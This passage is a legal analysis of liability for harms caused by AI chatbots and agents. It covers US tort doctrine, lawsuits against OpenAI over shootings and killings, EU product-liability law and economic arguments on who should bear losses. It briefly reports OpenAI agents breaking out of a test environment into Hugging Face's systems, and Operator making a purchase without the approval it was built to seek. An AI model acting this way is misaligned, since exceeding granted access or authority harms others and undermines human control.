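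A year earlier, another federal appeals court had rejected similar claims over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The victims in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) alleged that a company had sold explosive-grade material as ordinary fertilizer. The court ruled that the company could not have foreseen the attack and had no special responsibility to protect the public from the bombers. The product liability claim failed because Oklahoma law required the product to be less safe than its ordinary consumer would expect. Fertilizer's ordinary consumer is a farmer, and the victims did not claim that this fertilizer was less safe for farm use than a farmer would expect.

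Under the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, someone else's deliberate crime does not excuse a careless person if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a lobby door without a working lock cannot blame the burglar, because a lock is meant to keep burglars out.

The New Hampshire Supreme Court took a similar view of information brokers in 2003. Docusearch, an online firm, had sold Amy Boyer's workplace address to a man who was stalking her, and he went there and killed her. The court held that a broker must take reasonable care when it sells someone's personal information, because stalking is a foreseeable result of such sales.

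The fertilizer makers sold to distributors and had no contact with the bombers, while Docusearch took the killer's orders itself. OpenAI is like Docusearch in this respect, since every conversation passes through its computers. But nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT wants help with something harmless, whereas most people who pay to find a stranger's workplace have some interest in that particular person. OpenAI's strongest comparison is with a maker whose product millions of people use safely.

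### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A survivor filed a separate suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

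The argument that OpenAI could not have known worked for the fertilizer makers, but it is harder to win on a motion to dismiss. OpenAI must show that the gunman's messages, as the plaintiff describes them, would not have alarmed a reasonable company. It may also say that nobody at the company read them. Courts have not settled whether a company "knows" what its chatbot processes, but a plaintiff can avoid that question by arguing that OpenAI should have had software or staff to notice the messages.

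The argument about warning applies only to a claim that OpenAI should have told someone about the gunman, not to a claim that ChatGPT's replies helped or encouraged him. American courts rarely hold people liable for failing to stop a stranger's crime, but they are much more willing to hold them liable for a danger they helped create, as with the California radio station whose contest led to a fatal crash.

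Florida law helps the plaintiff somewhat at this stage. Since 1992 its courts have asked whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable general area of risk, and have left the particular chain of events mostly to the jury. OpenAI would reply that a general-purpose chatbot no more creates a risk of shootings than a library does. The outcome may depend on what the chatbot told the gunman. Giving him facts he could have found in any reference book is much like what a library does, but praising his plan or helping him improve it is closer to the radio contest.

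If the case reaches a jury, blaming the gunman may not reduce what OpenAI owes. In 1997 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that businesses sued by a man shot in a store's parking lot could not reduce their liability by blaming the unknown gunman. The state legislature changed the rule for owners of premises in 2023. It is uncertain whether the older rule still applies to a software company, but if it does, OpenAI could owe all the damages even though someone else committed the crime.

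### Suits by state attorneys general

Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, in a case that links ChatGPT to a mass shooting. In September the attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop the company from developing models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits. The states coordinated the eight complaints but filed them separately, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in them. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. As in the private suits, no court has yet accepted the allegations.

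The user's conduct is usually a weaker defense against a state than against a private plaintiff. Consumer-protection laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties for a deceptive practice without proving that it injured a particular person. If OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, a particular user's breach of the terms would not be a defense. But these suits do little for victims, because the penalties normally go to the state.

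### Two suits over one killing

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco, and its case is one of the twelve in the coordinated proceeding. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, filed *Lyons v. OpenAI* in federal court in California.

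The bank has the better claim in almost every respect. Adams did not have the conversations with ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot say that she misused it in them. OpenAI's main defense will be that her son's act was a superseding cause. The fertilizer cases help OpenAI less here than they would in an ordinary murder case, because the bombers had their reasons before they bought anything. If ChatGPT strengthened the belief that led Soelberg to kill, his act was not independent of ChatGPT. OpenAI can still argue that his illness would have led him to kill anyway, and the bank would have to prove otherwise.

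Lyons has to overcome the fact that her claim on behalf of Soelberg's estate rests on his own crime. Many courts refuse to compensate people for the results of their own serious crimes, and jurors who could divide the blame might put most of it on Soelberg. She argues that he was too ill to choose freely and that the same product harmed him. Even if a court agreed, it could find it hard to award money to a killer's estate on the same facts that entitled his victim's estate to compensation.

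### When the company already knew about the user

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she described scenarios of gun violence. Its staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it. According to a later court order, she opened a second account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Altman has published a letter saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

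Some of the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police, Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia, which has also sued, makes a similar allegation about the company's leadership, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

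OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, according to Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Moving them there could greatly reduce what the plaintiffs can recover, because Canada caps compensation for pain and suffering. OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to tell the police. It filed that argument weeks before it became fully public on December 7, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

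OpenAI says that a chatbot company does not have the duties of a therapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". The argument depends on a California case. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognizes such a threat must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

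That defense is fairly strong under existing law. In 1980 the same court ruled that a county did not have to warn a neighborhood before releasing a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child there and, once released, did so. The public account of Van Rootselaar's June messages does not show that she named a victim. The plaintiffs also have to prove that a report to the police about eight months before the attack would have led officers to prevent it.

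A broad duty to report would also have drawbacks. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in 100,000 of them (an invented rate) described gun violence in a given week, OpenAI would have to assess 7,000 accounts, many belonging to novelists, gamers or people having a bad day. This objection is weaker for this account, because employees had already picked it out and discussed calling the police.

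OpenAI can cite the ban as what a careful company should do with a dangerous user, while the plaintiffs can cite it as evidence that OpenAI recognized the danger and then failed to keep her from coming back. Someone who begins to help a stranger must not carelessly leave the stranger worse off. But it is doubtful that the ban made anyone in Tumbler Ridge less safe, unless others held back because they believed OpenAI was dealing with her.

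OpenAI's figures also support both sides. The company says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also says that her use fell by more than 90 percent after she complained about newer versions and said she would use another AI model. This is good evidence that the safeguards did something, and it supports OpenAI's reply that she could have turned elsewhere. But the refusals also mean that the system treated one person's requests as unacceptable more than 1,800 times, and a call to the police would have been no less useful if she had switched to a competitor's chatbot.

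OpenAI says that the plaintiffs, like the Raines, have quoted the chats selectively. It wanted to keep the quoted passages sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, allowing only small redactions. She noted that the Canadian police had not asked for secrecy. Her order concerned access to documents, and neither she nor any jury has found that ChatGPT helped the shooter.

A stalking lawsuit in San Francisco includes a claim of negligent entrustment, another possible way to hold a company responsible for a user it knew about. Under this rule, someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend is liable for the crash. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. She says OpenAI's automatic system suspended his account over messages about weapons, an employee restored it the next day, and the company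 later failed to act on her own report of abuse.

The rule usually applies to things, such as cars and guns, so OpenAI can argue that access to a chatbot is a service and that the company entrusted nothing to the man. Doe has a good reply, because a car seller loses control when the buyer drives away, but OpenAI could close the account at any time and, according to her, had closed it and then reopened it. She will have more trouble showing that the danger OpenAI knew about matches the harm, as the rule requires. A warning about weapons is weak notice that a man will harass a former girlfriend. Her own report was much better notice, but it can support a claim only for what he did after she made it.

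In the home agent's case, a deployer with this kind of knowledge would be in a worse position than OpenAI. Suppose an owner asks the agent to scald a visitor, the deployer's staff see the request and close the account, and the owner opens a new one for the same house. If the agent then burned a visitor, the deployer could no longer call it a crime that it had no reason to expect. It would also have known which house was dangerous, and it could have protected the visitor without calling the police, by refusing to let any account at that address control the water heater.

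## What European law and new American bills provide

American courts are working through these questions case by case, but the European Union has answered several of them in legislation. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Member states must change their own laws to carry out the directive, so an injured person will normally sue under national law. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said after December 9, which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither the old rules nor the new ones, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

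Like American strict liability, the directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation.

### Software and its makers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product. Its recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles and help courts interpret them, list AI systems as an example and count software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The dispute that divided Judge Conway and Judge Kuhl should therefore not arise in Europe.

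Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book or a media file. A European chatbot company could use this exception to argue that nobody can sue over what its chatbot wrote, much as the American court separated the mushroom guidebook's paper from its advice. The exception would not help a company whose agent changes the temperature of a water heater. The recitals treat a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature as a component of the fridge if the manufacturer controls the service.

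The deployer of the home agent counts as the manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own name. The developer is liable for its model as a component if the model was defective and made the agent defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the deployer's design or from the deployer's instructions to it. A developer would use this defense if its model normally pauses before risky actions and the deployer had added the automatic-approval switch. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as the largest American developers are, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.

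The directive also deals with updates better than the American rules do. A Texas court has to ask what was feasible when the product left its maker's control, which is hard to do for an agent that changes every week. Under the directive, an agent stays within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can update it, and the manufacturer is liable for defects that its updates introduce or that a missing safety update leaves in place. An agent put on the market before the new rules apply falls under the 1985 rules. A later update could bring it under the new ones, but only if it changed the agent so much that it was in effect a new product.

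### Misuse and warnings

Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, except that claimants cannot choose another test and never have to prove a reasonable alternative design. A safer rival on the market does not by itself make a product defective, but it is useful evidence of what people can expect.

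Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". According to the recitals, this includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration, or the predictable behavior of children. An owner who approves an agent's request while cooking dinner closely resembles the distracted operator.

An owner who deliberately turns on automatic approval is harder to classify. The deployer will say that this owner chose to break a clear rule rather than losing concentration, and that the choice was unreasonable. The owner's best answer comes from another recital, on the burden of proof, under which foreseeable use includes ordinary use "as determined by the design and construction of the product". Switching on a setting that the deployer built looks like ordinary use in that sense. The same recital covers use that results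 from lawful and readily predictable behavior, and the deployer's own records may show how predictable the owner's behavior was. Using the agent to burn a guest on purpose would be unlawful, so it would probably fall outside the test.

On warnings, the recitals are much closer to *Uniroyal* than to *Hood*. They state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The word "otherwise" leaves some room for argument, because a court must consider a product's instructions when it decides whether the product is defective. The deployer could argue that an agent with a clear approval rule was never defective, much as Justice Hecht argued that a court should judge the tire together with its label. This reading is reasonable for a danger that users can easily avoid, such as leaning over a tire,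 but weak for a houseguest who has no way of knowing that the rule exists.

A deployer also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent behaved unexpectedly. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This answers most of the argument about the article on bacteria. It resembles the view that Abungu urges on American judges, and it applies to deployers as well as developers. Manufacturers keep one related defense, which is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A deployer could hardly prove that after years of published research on people who click through warnings.

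### Proving the claim

The guest still has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but several rules make this easier. Once the guest presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the deployer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its records of how often owners approve requests. If the deployer does not, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the guest shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury under ordinary circumstances. The guest would argue that scalding water from a bathroom tap is an obvious malfunction, and the deployer would reply that nothing malfunctioned, since the agent did what its settings allowed.

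In technically complex cases, a guest who would face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or its link to the injury need only show that the defect, or the link, is likely. The recitals give AI as an example and add that claimants do not have to explain how the system works inside. The deployer can try to rebut all of these presumptions. American plaintiffs can often demand more of a company's records before trial than European claimants can, but in a state such as Texas they must prove through expert witnesses that a particular safer design would probably have worked.

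### What the guest and the owner receive

The directive differs most from American law in how much the guest can collect. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. In the earlier example, the owner bore half the fault for a $300,000 injury, so several liability limited the guest to $150,000 from the two companies together. With the same loss in euros, the guest could collect the full €300,000 from the deployer under the directive. If the developer's model was also defective, the two companies would be jointly liable, and the guest could demand the whole amount from either.

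Depending on national law, a company that has paid the guest may be able to recover part of the money from the owner. If the owner has only €30,000, the companies rather than the guest bear the rest of the loss.

The rule would also have changed *Stark v. Ford*, in which a girl lost her claim over a defective seat belt because of what her father had probably done to it. In Europe her father would have counted as a third party, and if the court had still found the belt defective, his act could not have reduced her compensation.

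This protection depends on a finding that the product was defective, so the deployer has a strong reason to contest it. An American jury that blames both sides can divide the loss, but a European court may decide that the agent was not defective if it thinks the owner's behavior was too unreasonable to foresee, which would leave the guest with no product claim. I expect this to be rare when the deployer itself supplied the setting.

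If the owner is the one scalded, the court may reduce the compensation or refuse it. The directive sets no percentages and no cutoff, so an owner with half the blame might receive €150,000, and owners with 51 percent would not automatically lose everything, as they would in Texas.

Article 15 forbids contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person, so a cap of one year's fees in the deployer's terms of use would not bind even an owner who had clicked "agree". A member state presumably could not copy North Carolina's statute on ignored instructions either.

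### Which losses count

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized harm to psychological health, which would matter to people who say a chatbot made them ill. It also covers property damage, except to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. Under the old rules, victims bore the first €500 of property damage themselves. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software maker's guide, that this deduction disappears.

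The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers the destruction of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. If an agent wiped a family's photographs, its manufacturer could therefore be liable for the cost of recovering them, unless the family had a free backup.

The owner who paid the forged invoice gets nothing under the directive, because the recitals exclude purely economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article on companies that sell agents under their own brand, likewise states that these companies are liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. The owner would have to rely on the contract or on national negligence law, which the directive does not change. Europe and the United States reach much the same result here.

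### Countries that are late

Member states had until December 9, 2026, to change their laws, but less than four months before the deadline only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest advanced. Seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no visible progress. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, Januschewsky reported.

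Delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A guest scalded in a country that had missed the deadline would have to sue under the old national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. The guest might also have a claim against the state for acting late.

National laws will differ somewhat even after all of them are in place. Finland, for example, does not let manufacturers argue in their defense that a defect was undiscoverable, and Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the rule on complex cases.

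### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems before they cause harm. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. An owner who stops checking an agent's requests fits this definition well.

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The seller of the home agent would be a provider. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system in the course of work, so a hotel that ran its boilers with the agent would be a deployer, but a homeowner would not.

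Providers of high-risk systems must identify the dangers that foreseeable misuse could create. They must first remove or reduce each danger through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and then give instructions and, where appropriate, training. This is close to the American rule that a warning does not replace a reasonably safer design. Providers must also build systems so that people can oversee them, and take account of people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

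Organizations that use high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. A business that breaks the usage rules for such a system may therefore be breaking the law.

These high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for the regulated products. The home agent is probably not high-risk, because managing a household is not on the Act's list of uses, but it might qualify if it served as a safety component of the heater.

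The Act lets regulators fine a company that ignores its duties, but it does not compensate the person harmed. A breach can still help that person in court, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a product defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks a legally required record-keeping function.

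The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

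### Bills in Congress

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act comes closest to the European approach. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, and it remains a bill. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office. For claims under the new law, this would settle whether AI is a product or a service. Developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable care, among other grounds. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

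As introduced, the bill would treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially modified a system, or intentionally misused it, and so caused the harm. Training the developer's model not to pause before risky actions would very likely count as substantial modification. Intentional misuse is harder to define. Someone who turns on automatic approval against the instructions means to skip the approval requests but not to hurt anyone, and a court would have to decide whether intending to skip the requests is enough.

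A newer Senate proposal concerns hacking. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other incidents followed. Johnson (2026) explained in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law at issue in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, fits such cases poorly because prosecutors must prove that a person knew the access was unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thought that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it did not know its agents could do this.

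On September 29, Hawley announced that he would propose making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a hearing the next day, he argued that agents are products and that companies that make them recklessly should pay for the damage. By October 1, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, had introduced the bill, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

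The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarizes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would amend the hacking law and create both criminal and civil liability. Operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and had not taken reasonable precautions against it, a test much like ordinary negligence. If the home agent broke into a neighbor's thermostat to compare heating settings, the company could be liable for what it should have foreseen, but an owner who had stopped checking on the agent would probably not be.

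The bill would not help the scalded guest or the owner who paid the forged invoice, since neither loss involves hacking. Its prospects are also uncertain. Roll Call noted that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and with President Trump, who had just secured voluntary safety commitments from AI executives.

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, presented the CLAIM Act, a House proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the act as draft legislation.

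### Florida and California

The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which draws on Florida crimes including the Florida State University shooting, would create criminal and civil liability for companies that fail to fix known loopholes in their systems, according to the news site Forkast. Like the claims over Tumbler Ridge, such a rule depends on what the company knew. It would be strongest against a company that had watched users get around a safeguard and done nothing. The home agent's automatic-approval switch is a feature the deployer chose to offer, so it would be hard to call a loophole, even though it may be more dangerous than one.

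Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer, deployer and owner of the home agent could not defend against the guest's claim by saying that the agent chose the temperature on its own.

Under the California law, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. A company that can no longer blame its agent therefore has more reason to blame the user.

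## Arguments over who should bear the loss

A legislature, or a court free to depart from precedent, could set aside comment j, the economic loss rule and the line between products and services. It would then have to predict how companies and users would respond to each possible rule, and decide whether the result would be fair to the people who pay.

### Who can prevent the accident most cheaply

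Scholars who want companies to pay usually begin with the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this idea into a test that is easier for courts to apply than Hand's formula. A court would only have to decide which party was in the better position to weigh the cost of the precaution against the loss and act on the result.

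For the home agent, that party is usually the deployer. It can set a maximum temperature for every heater at once, while each owner would have to learn how quickly hot water burns and remember it whenever a request appeared. The deployer can also see patterns across accidents. If owners in ten cities approve the same dangerous request, it can learn of all ten accidents, while each owner knows of only one. Justice Roger Traynor made a similar argument in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a California Supreme Court case about a bottle that burst. In an excerpt on Jim Whitney's economics course page, he reasons that manufacturers can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring, which the public cannot do.

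Several writers on AI argue that developers are the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that developers choose the training data, the model's design and the safeguards, and that outsiders can rarely find or fix a fault in such opaque systems. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that users usually lack both technical expertise and real control. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars that developers are the least-cost avoiders, with a range of caveats, but does not itself argue for that view.

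These writers mostly have developers in mind, but the test may place the loss on a different company. A developer can train a model to be cautious about hot water, but only the deployer of the home agent can build a limit into the heater's controller.

*Liability for Accidents*, an economic survey (Shavell, 2005), explains that this idea is limited because it assumes either side could prevent the accident alone, so that only the side that can do so more cheaply needs to act. Many accidents with agents depend on what both sides do, and a good rule should then give both a reason to be careful.

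### When both sides can take care

Suppose a lawmaker lets owners claim for purely financial losses, such as the loss from the forged invoice. The deployer can guard against that loss by delaying payments to new payees, which costs $20 per household a year, including the inconvenience. The owner can guard against it by reading the agent's 125 payment requests a year, which takes about 37 minutes of time worth $15.

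To illustrate the rules with invented figures, suppose that with neither precaution, one household in 100 loses $10,000 to a forger each year, an expected loss of $100 per household. The delay alone reduces that to $40, reading alone to $50, and both together to $10. Taking both precautions is best, because the total cost of the precautions and the remaining loss is then lowest, at $45.

| Who bears the loss | What the deployer does | What the owner does | Yearly cost per household |
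|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, always | Adds the delay | Does not read | $20 + $40 = $60 |
| Owner, always | Adds nothing | Reads | $15 + $50 = $65 |
| Deployer, unless the owner failed to read | Adds the delay | Reads | $20 + $15 + $10 = $45 |

If the deployer always pays, the owner gains nothing by reading, because a refund covers any loss. The deployer still adds the delay, because spending $20 saves it $60 in refunds. If the owner always pays, the owner spends $15 on reading to avoid $50 of losses, but the deployer has no reason to add the delay, because buyers cannot judge its value when they choose an agent. Under the last rule, the owner reads, because not reading saves $15 but leaves the owner with an expected loss of $40. The deployer expects owners to read and still adds the delay, because spending $20 saves it $40.

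Shavell shows that this result holds generally. Strict liability with a defense for the victim's carelessness leads both sides to take the right amount of care, and so do the usual negligence rules, provided courts set the standard of care correctly. Dividing the loss can work too. In the example, owners would read if careless ones bore more than $15 of the $40 loss, or 37.5 percent.

The proviso about the standard of care matters a great deal for agents. Suppose the home agent sends 1,000 payment requests a year instead of 125. Reading them would take five hours, worth $120, and save at most $100, so no owner would do it. The delay alone is now the best precaution, at a total cost of $60. But if a court still treated the failure to read as fault and rejected the owner's claim, the deployer would never have to pay. It could then drop the delay, and the total cost would rise to $100.

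Dividing the loss does less damage here, because the deployer would keep the delay as long as it bore more than a third of the loss. A third of the $60 that the delay saves is $20, which is what the delay costs. This is a strong argument against statutes such as North Carolina's, which can bar the whole claim, and against calling users careless for skipping a step that hardly anyone takes.

Opponents of company liability often say that users will take less care if someone else pays. The first row of the table shows why this is a reasonable worry, but how much less care people actually take is a factual question. Shavell suggests that drivers' caution may owe more to fear of injury or criminal punishment than to fear of being sued. A water heater's owner who could be scalded has a similar reason to be careful, whoever pays the hospital. A user who will get a full refund of stolen money has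 much less to fear, so a defense for user fault is more useful in the invoice case than in the water heater case.

Lawsuits also cost money. Shavell cites estimates that legal and administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, likewise reports that only about half the money awarded reaches victims. If each dollar of compensation cost another dollar to deliver and nobody changed their behavior, making the deployer always pay would cost $100 per household, as much as taking no precautions. Leaving the loss with the owner would still cost $65, because nobody would sue. Company liability with a defense would cost $55, or more if the parties fought over whether the owner had read the request. It would still be the cheapest rule, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

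Buyers might also reward safe companies without any lawsuits. In 2010 Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, concluded that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, as Hylton (2013) notes. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. Market pressure is probably weaker for home agents than for widely sold products with long safety records, because few owners could compare two agents' rates of forged payments. It protects guests even less, because they buy nothing from the deployer.

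### Spreading the cost

Traynor also argued that an injury can overwhelm one person, while a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. In the earlier example, the expected $400,000 a year in scald losses comes to $4 for each of the 100,000 households, while an unlucky family without insurance could face $1 million. Buyers also learn something about the risk when its cost is included in the price. Shavell shows that when people underestimate a product's danger, strict liability corrects the price, so they don't buy too much of it.

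In *Products Liability: The Gathering Storm* (1977), the law professor Richard Epstein objected that the spreading argument is too broad. If the aim is to help people who cannot bear a loss, it makes no difference whether an agent, an illness or an earthquake caused it. General insurance could cover all of these without lawyers arguing over defects. Epstein was then advising the American Insurance Association, a trade group, but the objection is sound, so the spreading argument alone cannot show that the company should pay.

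Supporters of company liability can answer that it not only spreads losses but also gives companies a reason to prevent them. Health insurance pays for the burn but gives the deployer no reason to limit the water temperature. A public compensation fund has the same weakness unless companies with worse records pay more into it. Such funds do waste less money. Ball cites an estimate that the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers 85 percent of its damages to victims.

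Spreading the loss also makes careful users pay for careless ones, as Justice Hecht objected in the tire case. Suppose the deployer always pays for forged invoices, and half the households read their payment requests out of habit. With the delay in place, a careful household costs the deployer $30 a year and a careless one $60. If the deployer charges every household the average of $45, each careful household pays $15 a year toward its neighbors' carelessness.

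A defense for user fault removes most of this subsidy. The deployer could also charge more to households that use automatic approval, since it knows which ones do. But the same person is often careful at one time and careless at another, as the fading attention of Anthropic's paid testers suggests. Some of the apparent subsidy between households is therefore insurance against users' own lapses.

### Users who know the rule

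One argument rests on personal responsibility rather than cost. Epstein complained of a "dual standard of responsibility" in which courts would hold a person liable for carelessly hurting someone else but overlook the same carelessness when that person was the one hurt and sued the manufacturer. One of his examples is a person who threw perfume on a lighted candle and could still recover damages because nobody had warned that perfume burns. He added that consumers who find a safe product too expensive or awkward may end up less safe, like a homeowner who stands on a table instead of buying the safe ladder.

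Herbosch, who would generally hold developers responsible, accepts part of this argument. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should share the blame, and so should someone who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. Protecting people from every such choice could keep useful but imperfect tools off the market.

A user may know a rule without knowing the risk behind it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that under British law, courts will often find it hard to call users negligent because users cannot foresee what an agent will do, though this may change as the dangers become better known. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of several generative-AI services and found that all of them made users responsible for the output, while none accepted responsibility for it or explained how users could control it.

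It can be unclear whether a user chose to accept a risk. Haykel recounts that in February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without asking, although OpenAI had built it to ask before making a purchase. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, which stored his payment details, but had never authorized it to buy anything on its own. It seems unfair to say that Fowler accepted the risk by logging in, but in the few places that still use contributory negligence, even a small mistake like that could defeat a negligence claim.

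Herbosch would hold users more responsible the better able they were to make an informed choice, which would also give companies a reason to explain the risks. Courts would then need to know what the user saw, and the company usually keeps those records. Yao would let courts count missing or selectively kept logs against the company that controlled them and, in some cases, require the company to prove its account.

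The moral and economic arguments support different conclusions when making users bear a loss would not change what they do. In the example with 1,000 payment requests, the economic model gives no reason to penalize an owner for not reading them. Someone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their choices might still penalize the owner, especially if the owner had knowingly switched off a less burdensome safeguard.

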